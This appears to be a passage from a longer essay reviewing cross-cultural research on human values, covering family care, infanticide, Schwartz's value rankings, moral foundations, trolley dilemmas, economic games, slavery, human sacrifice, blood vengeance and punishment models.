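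In all 27 countries, people rated caring for family and keeping a partner above finding a new one. The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Care for family exceeded partner-seeking by 1.62, and care for one's own children exceeded it by 1.67. Ko and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2021) raised the first figure from 1.54 by fixing coding errors in some of the Spanish data, but did not change the conclusions. Men were somewhat keener than women to find a partner (d = 0.24), and women scored somewhat higher on family care (d = 0.32), but both sexes put family first. Single people also put family first, by 1.03 in a pooled sample that included several American groups.

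A larger follow-up, by Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Family still matters*, covered 15,915 people in 42 countries. It reused the earlier data and added a new round of surveys in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The country averages appear in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (2022), from which these overall figures come:

| Motive (scale of 1 to 7) | 2016–2019, 32 countries | 2020, 29 countries |
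|---|---|---|
| Keeping a partner | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Caring for family | 5.66 | 5.70 |
| Caring for one's children | 5.37 | 5.76 |
| Belonging to a group | 4.98 | 5.05 |
| Status | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Avoiding disease | 4.02 | 4.61 |
| Finding a partner | 3.41 | 3.23 |

Family care scored higher than partner-seeking in every country in both rounds. The gap was narrowest in Japan before the pandemic (5.34 against 4.18) and widest in Nigeria during the pandemic (6.35 against 2.65). Average scores for family care ranged from 4.84 in Sweden to 6.43 in Senegal, all above the midpoint of 4. In the 19 countries surveyed in both rounds, concern about disease rose considerably (d = 0.53), while family care did not change significantly.

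These numbers are impressive, but the comparison favors family. Anyone can easily agree that family matters, while a happily married person has good reason to deny wanting a new partner. Ko and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also having 3,214 adults rank ten goals against one another. The family goals again ranked highest and partner-seeking ranked last, but the sample was not typical, with an average age of 47 and participants drawn from people interested in life coaching. Neither method shows how people would weigh a relative against a principle, or against a stranger in greater need.

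The samples are also narrower than the number of countries suggests. Many participants were students or online survey workers, and in many countries the whole sample came from one community or university. The surveys show that people in a wide range of modern countries say they put family first, but provide little evidence about foragers or parents in extreme poverty.

### Infanticide and neglect

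Parents in some societies have killed or abandoned newborns, and Locke and Hume disagreed about what such parents felt. Hamilton's rule can help explain this behavior. A mother is equally related to each of her children, but the rule can still favor unequal care because her care may help one child more than another. Suppose some food would raise a sickly newborn's chance of survival from 10% to 30%, but going without it would lower an older child's chance from 90% to 60%. Giving the food to the newborn would lower the expected number of surviving children by 0.1. A tendency to withhold care in such conditions could therefore evolve alongside a strong motive to care for children.

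The reasons people give for infanticide often fit this. In *Homicide* (1988), the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson examined ethnographers' reports from a sample of 60 societies. Most of the stated reasons were that the baby was deformed or very ill, that the husband was not the father, or that the mother could hardly have raised it, for example because she had twins, another small child or no man to support her. Wealthy Rajput clans in nineteenth-century India are a harder case, because they killed newborn daughters largely for reasons of marriage and status, though they could easily have fed them.

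The best-known modern account of neglect is *Death Without Weeping* (1992), by the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who worked in a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil where many infants died. She reported that mothers withheld care from babies who seemed weak or listless, believed these babies did not want to live, and showed little grief when they died. She concluded that mother love, as middle-class Westerners understand it, is a product of culture and circumstances rather than a natural instinct. Yet she also described nursing a starving boy back to health after his mother had given up on him, and finding mother and son devoted to each other years later.

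Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun disputed Scheper-Hughes's interpretation in *Angels with Wet Wings Won't Fly* (1988), a reply to her earlier articles. In their view, the mothers' calm was a way of mourning. Local people believed that a dead infant became an angel and that its mother's tears would wet its wings and keep it from flying. Nations and Rebhun also found that poor mothers went to great lengths to get treatment for sick children, and they blamed many deaths on the obstacles these women faced. If they are right, Scheper-Hughes mistook a rule against showing grief for a lack of grief.

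Scheper-Hughes later provided some of the best evidence that conditions affect how mothers care for their infants. In *No More Angel Babies on the Alto do Cruzeiro* (2013), she reported that infant deaths in the shantytown had fallen sharply, women were having fewer children, and mothers now expected each baby to live and held on to it. Religious ideas and public services had changed too, so we can't tell from her account what caused the shift in mothering. But it happened within a few decades, among much the same families, which is too fast for genetic change to explain.

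Other evidence supports this. Ko and colleagues cite research in which parents adjusted breastfeeding and sleeping beside their children according to the local threat from disease, war and famine. *Family support during childhood as a predictor of mate retention*, a study of Brazilian adults, found that people who had unpredictable childhoods without family support were less motivated to care for family. Those who had unpredictable childhoods with family support scored about the same as people with stable childhoods. The Brazilian finding is only a correlation, and people who dislike their relatives may remember less support.

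The hard cases seem to show a widespread motive to care for kin that responds to conditions, rather than the absence of that motive. Care for a particular child may be a conditional universal, which appears wherever parents have a reasonable prospect of raising that child. As with morality-as-cooperation, this reading can be tested only if researchers specify in advance which conditions should weaken care. Scarcity and poor prospects meet this requirement because Hamilton's rule predicts that they weaken care. The Rajput killings are harder to explain this way, and suggest that concern for a family's standing can override care for one of its members.

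### Who counts as family

Societies also differ over who is owed a relative's care. Human kinship includes spouses and in-laws, who are usually not close genetic relatives. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* points out that they may still share a genetic interest in the next generation. A man and his mother-in-law, for example, are both related to his wife's children. Some societies in lowland South America believe that a child can have more than one biological father, which gives several men a reason to provide for it. Kin groups can also give distant relatives the treatment due to brothers and sisters, according to *Extraordinary siblings* (Jones, 2025).

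All of this is consistent with a universal motive to help close kin, since even societies that define family very broadly include close relatives. But it makes "help your family" a less specific value than it sounds. Someone who classes dozens of distant cousins as siblings may owe them help that would count as charity elsewhere.

### The motive and the duty

Wanting to help a relative is different from thinking that one ought to. Paul Bloom's utilitarian friends, for example, recognise no special duty to kin but presumably love their children. A study described by Ko and colleagues also shows the difference. Participants listed ten rules that were important to them and rated how relevant each was to various goals. An American online sample of 139 people rated their rules as more relevant to family care than to finding a partner (d = 0.37). But how strongly people felt a given motive was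 only modestly and inconsistently related to how relevant they thought their rules were to it.

Many societies have a rule telling people to help their relatives, although Prinz's argument about incest would suggest that they need none if people already want to help. Jones argues that relatives who hold each other to helping should make larger sacrifices than they would alone. Suppose two sisters can each give their brother a benefit b at a cost c to herself. By Hamilton's rule, a sister acting alone should help only if c < b/2. If the sisters can hold each other to an agreement that both will help, each must count her own cost, half of her sister's cost, and half of the combined benefit of 2b. Each should then help if c + c/2 < b, or c < 2b/3, as if her relatedness to her brother were 2/3 instead of 1/2. With three sisters helping, the figure rises to 3/4.

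On this model, a family duty can require people to do more for relatives than they would from feeling alone, and relatives benefit from enforcing it on one another. The model does not show that real family duties arose this way, and Jones notes that such enforcement works best once it is already common. But it gives a reason to expect the duty to vary more than the motive, because the motive needs only the right cues, while the duty also depends on whether relatives live close enough to watch one another and whether a bad reputation harms them.

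## Do people in different countries weigh values and judge cases alike?

The 60-society study recorded which rules people approve of, but not how much weight they give each rule relative to the others. Two other kinds of research come closer to measuring that. In one, people in many countries rate the same list of values. In the other, they judge the same case or divide a sum of money under the same rules.

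### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz's theory sorts values by the goals behind them. He reasoned that values everywhere must serve people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the need of groups to survive. He derived ten types of value from these needs. Some, such as hedonism and power, are not moral values in the ordinary sense, so the list also shows how moral concerns rank against other things people want.

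Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared ratings from 63 nations. Respondents rated more than 50 single values, such as honesty and wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi averaged the single values within each broader type of value, then shifted every sample's scores to centre on 4, because people in some countries give higher ratings to everything.

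Their main evidence came from samples in 13 nations, each at least roughly representative of some population. The French sample of 2,339 people covered the whole country, but the Chinese sample was 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African sample was 249 employed white people in Midrand. To see whether the pattern held more widely, they repeated the analysis with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54.

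| Value | Goal | 13 nations | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one often deals with | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | Safety, harmony and stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
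| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ten scores with the average scores of the other nations in the same set. A correlation of 1 means that a nation had the same pattern of highs and lows as the others, and a correlation of 0 means that the patterns were unrelated. The median was 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. Across all three sets, 83% of samples correlated at 0.80 or more with the common ranking.

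Schwartz and Bardi say that ratings on this survey predict behaviour, including voting and cooperation, in a wide range of countries. This is their answer to the objection that people might praise benevolence without meaning it.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation across ten scores depends most on the scores furthest from the average, and here those are mainly the low ones. If a country gave power, tradition and stimulation the same low rating and the other seven values the same high rating, it would have no preference between benevolence and hedonism, but its scores would still correlate at 0.91 with the averages for the 13 nations. If a country gave the bottom three values their usual scores but reversed the order of the top seven, with hedonism first and benevolence seventh, its correlation would be 0.76, which is higher than that of French or Swiss teachers. So a correlation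 of 0.9 could reflect little more than agreement that power, tradition and stimulation matter less than the rest.

Teachers sampled in Singapore and students sampled in the United States had different priorities, even though each sample's ranking of values correlated at 0.89 with the common ranking for its group. The Singaporeans put security first and self-direction fifth, 1.5 standard deviations below the average for teachers. The Americans put achievement second, hedonism third and universalism seventh, though universalism is usually third among students. They rated hedonism 1.6 points higher than the Singaporeans did, and the usual gap between students and teachers accounts for only about 0.4 points of that.

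The largest departures from the common ranking came from Africa. In every black African sample of teachers or students, conformity ranked first and self-direction was unusually low. The average correlation with the common ranking was 0.80 for teachers in Africa and 0.73 for students, and the lowest of all was 0.57, for students in Uganda. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed a similar pattern. Schwartz and Bardi suggest, but did not test, that large, crowded households, often with several generations and the children of different mothers, cannot function without obedience and give children little of the privacy in which independence develops. The data were also poor in six samples, including ones from Uganda, Nigeria and Fiji, where the answers did not separate several of the ten values, perhaps because people were not used to rating abstract words on a numerical scale.

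If the explanation is right, the common ranking is a conditional universal, which depends on ways of living that most modern nations share. A society could then come to rank values differently without any change in its members' brains.

### Moral foundations and the case of purity

Schwartz's list covers values in general, while moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, covers only moral ones. According to the theory, evolution prepared people everywhere to respond to a few kinds of moral concern, and each culture builds its own morality on them. The original five were care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty, authority, and purity, which covers chastity, sacredness and disgust at degrading acts. Morality-as-cooperation does not treat purity as a separate category, and its family and group rules are narrower than a general concern about suffering.

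Researchers had used the theory's first questionnaire in dozens of cultures, but people in different countries answered it so differently that their scores were hard to compare. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed a new one with data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists usually study.) The new questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Someone high on equality agrees that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, while someone high on proportionality thinks that harder workers should end up with more. The two are only weakly correlated, at 0.21 on average.

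The main comparison covered 3,902 people in 19 nations. The last column below gives the standard deviation of the 19 national averages, calculated from Atari and colleagues' figures.

| Foundation | Lowest average | Highest average | Spread between nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 0.29 |
| Care | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 0.31 |
| Equality | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 0.32 |
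| Authority | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 0.40 |
| Purity | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 0.54 |

Japan has the lowest average on five of the six foundations, which probably reflects how Japanese respondents use rating scales more than it reflects their morals. Without Japan, the spread falls to 0.21 for care and 0.32 for loyalty, but stays at 0.54 for purity. Comparing answers within each country also avoids this problem. Care scored higher than purity in all 19 nations, but the gap ranged from 0.19 points in Egypt to 1.50 in Ireland.

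Much of the variation in purity is associated with religion. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. The same groups differed much less on care (4.18, 4.03 and 3.72).

Purity was also the one foundation that failed Atari and colleagues' test of comparability. They checked whether people in different countries with the same underlying level of concern would give the same answer to each question. For purity, about 40% of the estimates of people's baseline answers differed between nations, above the accepted limit of 25%. The worst item described the human body as a temple with something sacred inside. Some of the spread may therefore come from how people read the questions. But two of the purity items are about chastity and virginity, so the result fits Weeden and Kurzban's finding that countries differ more over reproductive matters than over cooperative ones.

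### Killing one person to save five

Ratings of abstract values don't show how people would judge a particular act. The most widely used test case for such judgments is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on a railway track. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In the loop version, someone can divert it as in the switch version, but it stops only because it hits the worker on the other track. In all three, intervening kills one person and saves five.

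Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers to three versions of the trolley problem from 70,000 visitors to a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the switch version, 72% in the loop version and 51% in the footbridge version. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Each country had at least 200 respondents, so such a consistent order is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the visitors were far from typical of their countries, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men.

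Support for the sacrifice varied much more across countries than the order of the cases did. People in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice anyone than people in the United States, but Awad and colleagues point out that these countries lie near the extremes of their regions, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between East and West. The best predictor they report is relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. Its correlation with support for the sacrifice was 0.67 for the switch and 0.64 for the footbridge. They suggest that people who would sacrifice one to save five seem untrustworthy, and that seeming untrustworthy does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. The data are only correlational, and the relationship depends mostly on the Asian countries.

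Pushing the man differs from flipping the switch in two ways that may explain why it seems worse. The killer uses personal force, meaning his own bodily effort, and the man's death is the means of saving the others instead of a side effect. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested both factors in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. Participants rated how acceptable the killing was on a scale from 1 to 9.

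Personal force made the killing less acceptable in all three clusters, by 0.59 points in the West, 0.85 in the East and 1.10 in the South. Using the death as a means also lowered the ratings in all three. The original American research had also found that force matters more when the death is a means. Bago and colleagues tested this with a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. They required a factor of at least 10 as evidence for the effect. It was over 100 billion in the West, 9.4 in the South and 0.6 in the East, so only the Western result met that threshold.

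These figures come from a small part of the sample. Bago and colleagues recruited 27,502 people but excluded 81% of them from the main analysis, most often because they already knew this kind of dilemma. The researchers had planned to have 1,800 people per cluster for the second test, but only 323 remained in the East. When they included everyone, the evidence became strong in the East too, though in a parallel story about a speedboat it was strong only in the West. The unclear results outside the West may reflect small samples and unfamiliar stories as much as different morals.

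Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act in trolley dilemmas, and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. Whether the trolley would kill its victims or only injure them made no difference to either group's answers. The Chinese participants were less willing to flip the switch than the English participants, and had a larger gap between what they would do and what they thought others would accept. Jiang and Harvey conclude that concern about other people's opinions influenced the Chinese participants more. If so, part of the difference between countries may come from how people manage their reputations rather than from how much they value five lives over one.

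Neither of the large studies included people who live by foraging or small-scale farming. The little evidence on such people is mixed, so living in a small, close-knit society evidently does not determine whether people accept sacrificing one person to save more. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on these dilemmas, reports that indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to make the sacrifice. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of farmers in Nicaragua, found high acceptance of it.

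### Accidents, mistakes and excuses

Many psychologists have assumed that people everywhere judge a deliberate harm more harshly than an accidental one. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza, the villagers of Yasawa in Fiji and Himba herders in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

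Participants heard stories in which a man hit someone, took another person's bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, while in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and how it would affect his reputation.

Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale by 5. It multiplied them by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning the well and only 1.5 for breaking the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but there was no significant overall effect on Yasawa or among the Himba. In some societies, people judged a man who poisoned the well by mistake about as harshly as one who did it knowingly.

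In a second set of stories, a man hit someone for different reasons. Self-defence excused him in every society, and so did necessity (he had to get past the victim to reach a bucket and put out a fire). Insanity and honest mistakes counted as strong excuses in the two Western samples but not on Yasawa. Sincerely believing that hitting weak people is good because it toughens them up did not excuse him in any society.

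The Yasawa results are puzzling, because recognising self-defence requires some attention to why a person acted. Yasawa lies in a part of the world where several peoples discourage speculation about what others are thinking. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Barrett, who led the ten-society study, and Saxe argue that no known society ignores mental states altogether. They think societies differ in which mental states count in which situations. In parts of Madagascar, for example, people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they readily distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. Western law likewise punishes drivers for speeding even if they did not mean to.

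Barrett and Saxe also describe a study in which researchers searched ethnographies for rules that set the same penalty for a harm, usually a death, whatever its cause. The researchers found some such rules in 16 of the 38 societies with enough information. Even these societies may have exceptions. The researchers classed the Igbo of Nigeria as an intermediate case, but one author on Igbo justice writes that the Igbo distinguish murder from manslaughter. The researchers also found evidence in 45 of 71 societies that a whole group could bear the guilt for one member's act.

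One statistical argument for this view is weaker than it looks. Barrett and Saxe note that, in the ten-society data, the combination of society and type of wrong explained about twice as much variation as the combination of society and intention. But the first combination measures how harshly each society judges, say, theft compared with poisoning, regardless of intention. The figure relevant to their claim, for society, type of wrong and intention together, was about the same size (0.23) as the figure for society and intention (0.26). So societies seem to differ both in how much intention matters in general and in where it matters. The samples were too small to say much more, since on average only about 16 people per society judged the deliberate or motivated version of each wrong.

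### Wrongs long ago and far away

How widely people think their moral rules apply is also part of the weight they give those rules. An influential school in psychology holds that adults everywhere treat rules about harm, rights and justice as binding at all times and places, whatever authorities say. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) expected the opposite on evolutionary grounds. Condemning a neighbour can deter him and improve one's own reputation, while condemning a stranger from long ago achieves little.

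Researchers read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. The stories included a man who beats his wife without provocation, a man who rapes a stranger and a man who bribes a witness so that the innocent party is punished. On average, 95% of participants rated each act as bad or extremely bad. The researchers then asked how bad each act would be if a local authority had said it was not bad, if it had happened long ago, and if it had happened in a distant society.

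Participants in all seven societies judged the acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority also softened judgements significantly in four societies, and the effect was in the same direction in the other three. The Ukrainian villagers softened their judgements most and the Yasawans least, with the Californians in between. But participants in every society still tended to think the distant acts wrong.

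The design made this result easier to obtain, because Fessler and colleagues analysed only the cases that a participant had first rated as bad or extremely bad. Participants who began at "extremely bad" could move only towards a milder judgement, so random changes of mind would also have looked like leniency. Random changes are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it was much stronger for some stories than others. Among the Shuar of South America and in the Ukrainian village, cheating a stranger at market was one of the wrongs whose ratings softened least with distance, while in California and on Yasawa it was one of those whose ratings softened most. The researchers also could not rule out that participants answered for the people of that time or place instead of for themselves.

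### Dividing money

Participants in the studies so far had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. In the ultimatum game, a selfish player who expected the other to be selfish too would offer almost nothing, and the other would accept it. Henrich, Boyd, Bowles and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), reported games played for real money in 15 small-scale societies. People in every society departed from the selfish model's predictions, but average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

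Refusals varied just as much. The Machiguenga almost never turned down a low offer, while some of the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea turned down offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family. Whale hunting requires a large crew and fixed rules for sharing the catch, so the Lamalerans may have applied those rules to the game.

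Children seem to acquire such rules over several years. House and colleagues studied children and adults in eight societies for *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (2020). Participants decided whether to give up a reward so that someone else would get one. Adults tended to choose what others in their society considered right. The researchers also told children that one choice or the other was right, and found that responsiveness to this information developed similarly in all eight societies. As this responsiveness increased during middle childhood, children's sharing came to differ between societies.

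This result matters to the argument from shared morals because it shows how an inherited capacity could make societies differ. If all children are disposed to learn whatever the people around them approve of, a common brain would lead them to learn norms in much the same way, while the norms themselves could differ between societies.

### What varies least and what varies most

The most stable findings are comparisons between values or between cases. People give more weight to the welfare of those close to them than to power, score higher on care than on purity, and are more willing to divert a trolley than to push a man in front of it. Every society in the ten-society study excused self-defence. Benevolence was also among the Schwartz values that varied least between nations, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.28 in all three sets of samples.

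The strength of these preferences varies much more. Purity varies most among the moral foundations, and hedonism varies most among Schwartz's values for both teachers (0.59) and students (0.65). Societies also differ widely on how much an honest mistake excuses, how much of a windfall a stranger should get, and whether independence matters more than obedience. Each study used its own scale, so nobody can say exactly whether purity varies more than offers in the ultimatum game, for example.

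Values can change a lot even if people still rank the cases in the same order. If support for pushing the man rose from 51% to 90%, and support for flipping the switch rose to 95%, the order would be the same, but people would have become far more willing to kill. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance of such killings has risen steadily over recent decades.

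## How far have human values already moved?

Most of the people in those surveys and experiments live in modern states, which are a small part of the human record. Any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA sequence, yet some societies have required practices that others find horrifying. The differences between these societies' norms give a rough measure of how far norms can move while the inherited brain stays nearly the same.

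People can differ in their practices without differing in their basic values. As Hume argued about the Athenian father, they may share a value but believe different things about the world. They may also agree about how to treat people who matter morally but disagree about which people those are.

Slavery, human sacrifice and blood vengeance are useful test cases because researchers have counted how many societies practised them. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson counted how many of the 186 societies in the standard sample held slaves. Joseph Watts and colleagues studied human sacrifice among the Austronesian peoples, who spread by sea from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island. The figures on blood vengeance come from older data sets that Curry and colleagues summarise in their supplement.

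| Practice | Societies in sample | Societies with the practice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 186 | 66 | 35% |
| Ritual human sacrifice | 93 | 40 | 43% |
| Revenge prescribed | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Vengeance by kin groups accepted | 168 | 90 | 54% |
| Vengeance by kin groups a moral duty | 168 | 38 | 23% |

Each society counts once, however small it was, so the shares do not show what proportion of people lived under these norms.

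### Slavery

Slavery affected far more people than the share of societies practising it suggests, because several of the largest states depended on it. Slave ships carried about 12.5 million Africans towards the Americas between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. The United States census of 1860 counted 3.95 million enslaved people, about one in eight of the population. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery by law. Those dates are 174 years apart, which is far too short for genetic change to explain the reversal. Behaviour has changed less than the norm. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

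Much of the evidence suggests that slaveholders had a narrower view than we do of who counts morally. Leviticus lets Israelites keep foreigners as slaves for life but forbids them to treat one another that way. Islamic law prohibited enslaving free Muslims. In 1787, British abolitionists adopted a seal showing a kneeling African in chains, with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" This appeal could persuade only people who already believed it was wrong to enslave a brother.

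Korea doesn't fit well with the explanation that people are enslaved because they are outsiders. By many estimates, around a third of its people were slaves in some periods, and nearly all of them were Koreans. Patterson argues that a slave is someone whose society no longer recognises their ties of birth, so insiders can become outsiders. But then being an outsider is partly a result of slavery and cannot fully explain it.

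Factual beliefs played a part too. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature because they could not deliberate for themselves, and American slaveholders made similar claims about race. Such beliefs suited the people who held them, so better information alone might not have changed many minds.

A society can approve of all seven cooperative rules and still allow slavery, because the rules don't specify what can be property or who belongs to the group. Respect for property, the most widespread of the rules, even helped to defend slavery. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

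### Human sacrifice

Austronesian languages descend from a language spoken on Taiwan roughly 5,000 years ago. The differences among the 93 Austronesian cultures that Watts and colleagues studied therefore arose within a few thousand years, among peoples with a common origin.

In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), Watts and colleagues tested the idea that sacrifice helped rulers keep power. According to IFLScience, they found sacrifice in 5 of 20 egalitarian societies (25%), 17 of 46 moderately stratified ones (37%) and 18 of 27 highly stratified ones (67%). These figures alone can't show whether sacrifice strengthened hierarchy or resulted from it, so the researchers placed the cultures on a family tree based on their languages. They then estimated the order in which sacrifice and hierarchy had appeared and disappeared along its branches.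 They concluded that sacrifice made high stratification more likely to arise and less likely to disappear.

The reconstruction depends on the tree and on the quality of the original reports. Many of these reports came from explorers and missionaries, some of whom had reason to make local religion look savage. Scientific American also warned against generalising too far from this kind of study.

Beliefs about the supernatural partly explain human sacrifice. In PsyPost's *Ritual slaughter* (2016), an article for general readers, Watts describes Chinese and Egyptian rulers' tombs with pits holding the bodies of hundreds of people, whose spirits were supposed to help the ruler in the afterlife. Someone who believes that one death will save a village from an angry god faces a choice much like the footbridge dilemma, in which many people today would push one man to his death to save several others.

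But the choice of victims suggests that the circle of concern mattered as well. Watts told The Christian Science Monitor that high-status people usually initiated the ritual and the victims were usually of low status, such as slaves or captives. If fear of the gods were the whole explanation, we would expect more chiefs to have been sacrificed. But sacrifice did not require contempt for the victim, since the Inca sometimes sacrificed the children of local nobles.

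It is also unclear whose values the record describes. If sacrifice kept rulers in power, many of their subjects may have feared it without approving of it. In that case, an observer who recorded the priests' explanation as the whole society's morality would have overstated how much human values vary.

### Blood vengeance

Revenge differs from slavery and sacrifice because avengers often appeal to values that others share. An avenger can cite loyalty to his family and the duty to repay what others do, both among the seven rules. Yet of the 168 societies in the data on kin groups, 78 did not accept such vengeance, 52 accepted it without requiring it, and 38 made it a moral duty.

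Circumstances probably explain some of this. Where there are no police or courts, a family known to avenge its dead is safer than one known to forgive. Many societies also believe that a whole group can bear the guilt for one member's act, and in those societies killing a murderer's brother makes more sense.

Albania's communist government suppressed blood feuds for more than forty years, but it did not remove the willingness to kill for honour. The feuds quickly revived in the north after the state weakened in the 1990s. Families there still remembered the customary code, so both that tradition and the loss of order may have contributed.

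Of the three practices, vengeance gives the best evidence that people rank values differently. Two societies can agree about the facts and about who belongs to the family, and still disagree about whether loyalty to the dead matters more than peace.

### Forty years of surveys

The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981, allows recent change to be measured more directly. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in the 76 national cultures it had covered at least twice. They took 40 questions from all seven rounds of the survey, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country. They then measured the standard deviation of those averages in each round, which rises as countries move apart.

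The spread between countries grew for 27 of the 40 questions. The seven questions that diverged most concerned homosexuality, euthanasia, obedience in children, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children.

Some countries moved in opposite directions. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Other countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the difference between them grew by half.

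Countries have also become more like their neighbours in their values. Jackson and Medvedev tested how well features of a pair of countries predicted how similar their values were. The standardised coefficient for geographic closeness rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Wealth was the strongest predictor overall, and countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values.

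The average divergence was small. By the main estimate, the spread grew by 0.004 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.024 over the whole period. Because the set of countries changed from round to round, Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. The spread among those countries was wider in the 2000s than in the 1990s but did not change significantly after that.

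The choice of questions matters even more. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared answers from 18 countries in 1995–1998 and 2010–2014. They found a worldwide shift towards traits typical of rich Western countries, and convergence in the qualities parents want in their children. This seems to conflict with the divergence over obedience, but the two studies used different countries, periods and measures.

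The questions that produced the largest divergence cover contested matters such as divorce, not whether people should help their kin. Countries could diverge on all seven and still share Schwartz's ranking, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. The survey shows that attitudes to individual freedom can change a great deal within one lifetime, but it provides little evidence about the most widely shared rules.

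### How punishment can support almost any norm

Harmful customs can last for centuries. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson proposed a reason in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In their model, people punish anyone who breaks a norm or fails to punish those who do. Once such people are common, they can keep almost any behaviour in place, whether or not it benefits the group.

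A simplified version shows why. Suppose a group has n members, and following its norm costs a person c. Each act of compliance also changes everyone's payoff by g, which is positive if the custom helps the group and negative if it harms it. Someone who breaks the norm saves c and gives up g, but each of the other n − 1 members then imposes a penalty p. Following the norm pays when

(n − 1)p > c − g

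Let n = 11, c = 5, g = −2 and p = 1. Someone who disobeys alone gains 7 but loses 10 in penalties, so everyone obeys. Yet each person loses 5 by complying and another 22 from the harm done by all 11 members, which leaves them 27 worse off than if the norm did not exist.

Punishers also bear a loss, say k for each violator they punish. If the others treat a refusal to punish like any other violation, someone who refuses saves k but loses (n − 1)p. Punishing is therefore the better choice when (n − 1)p > k, which in this example means when k is below 10.

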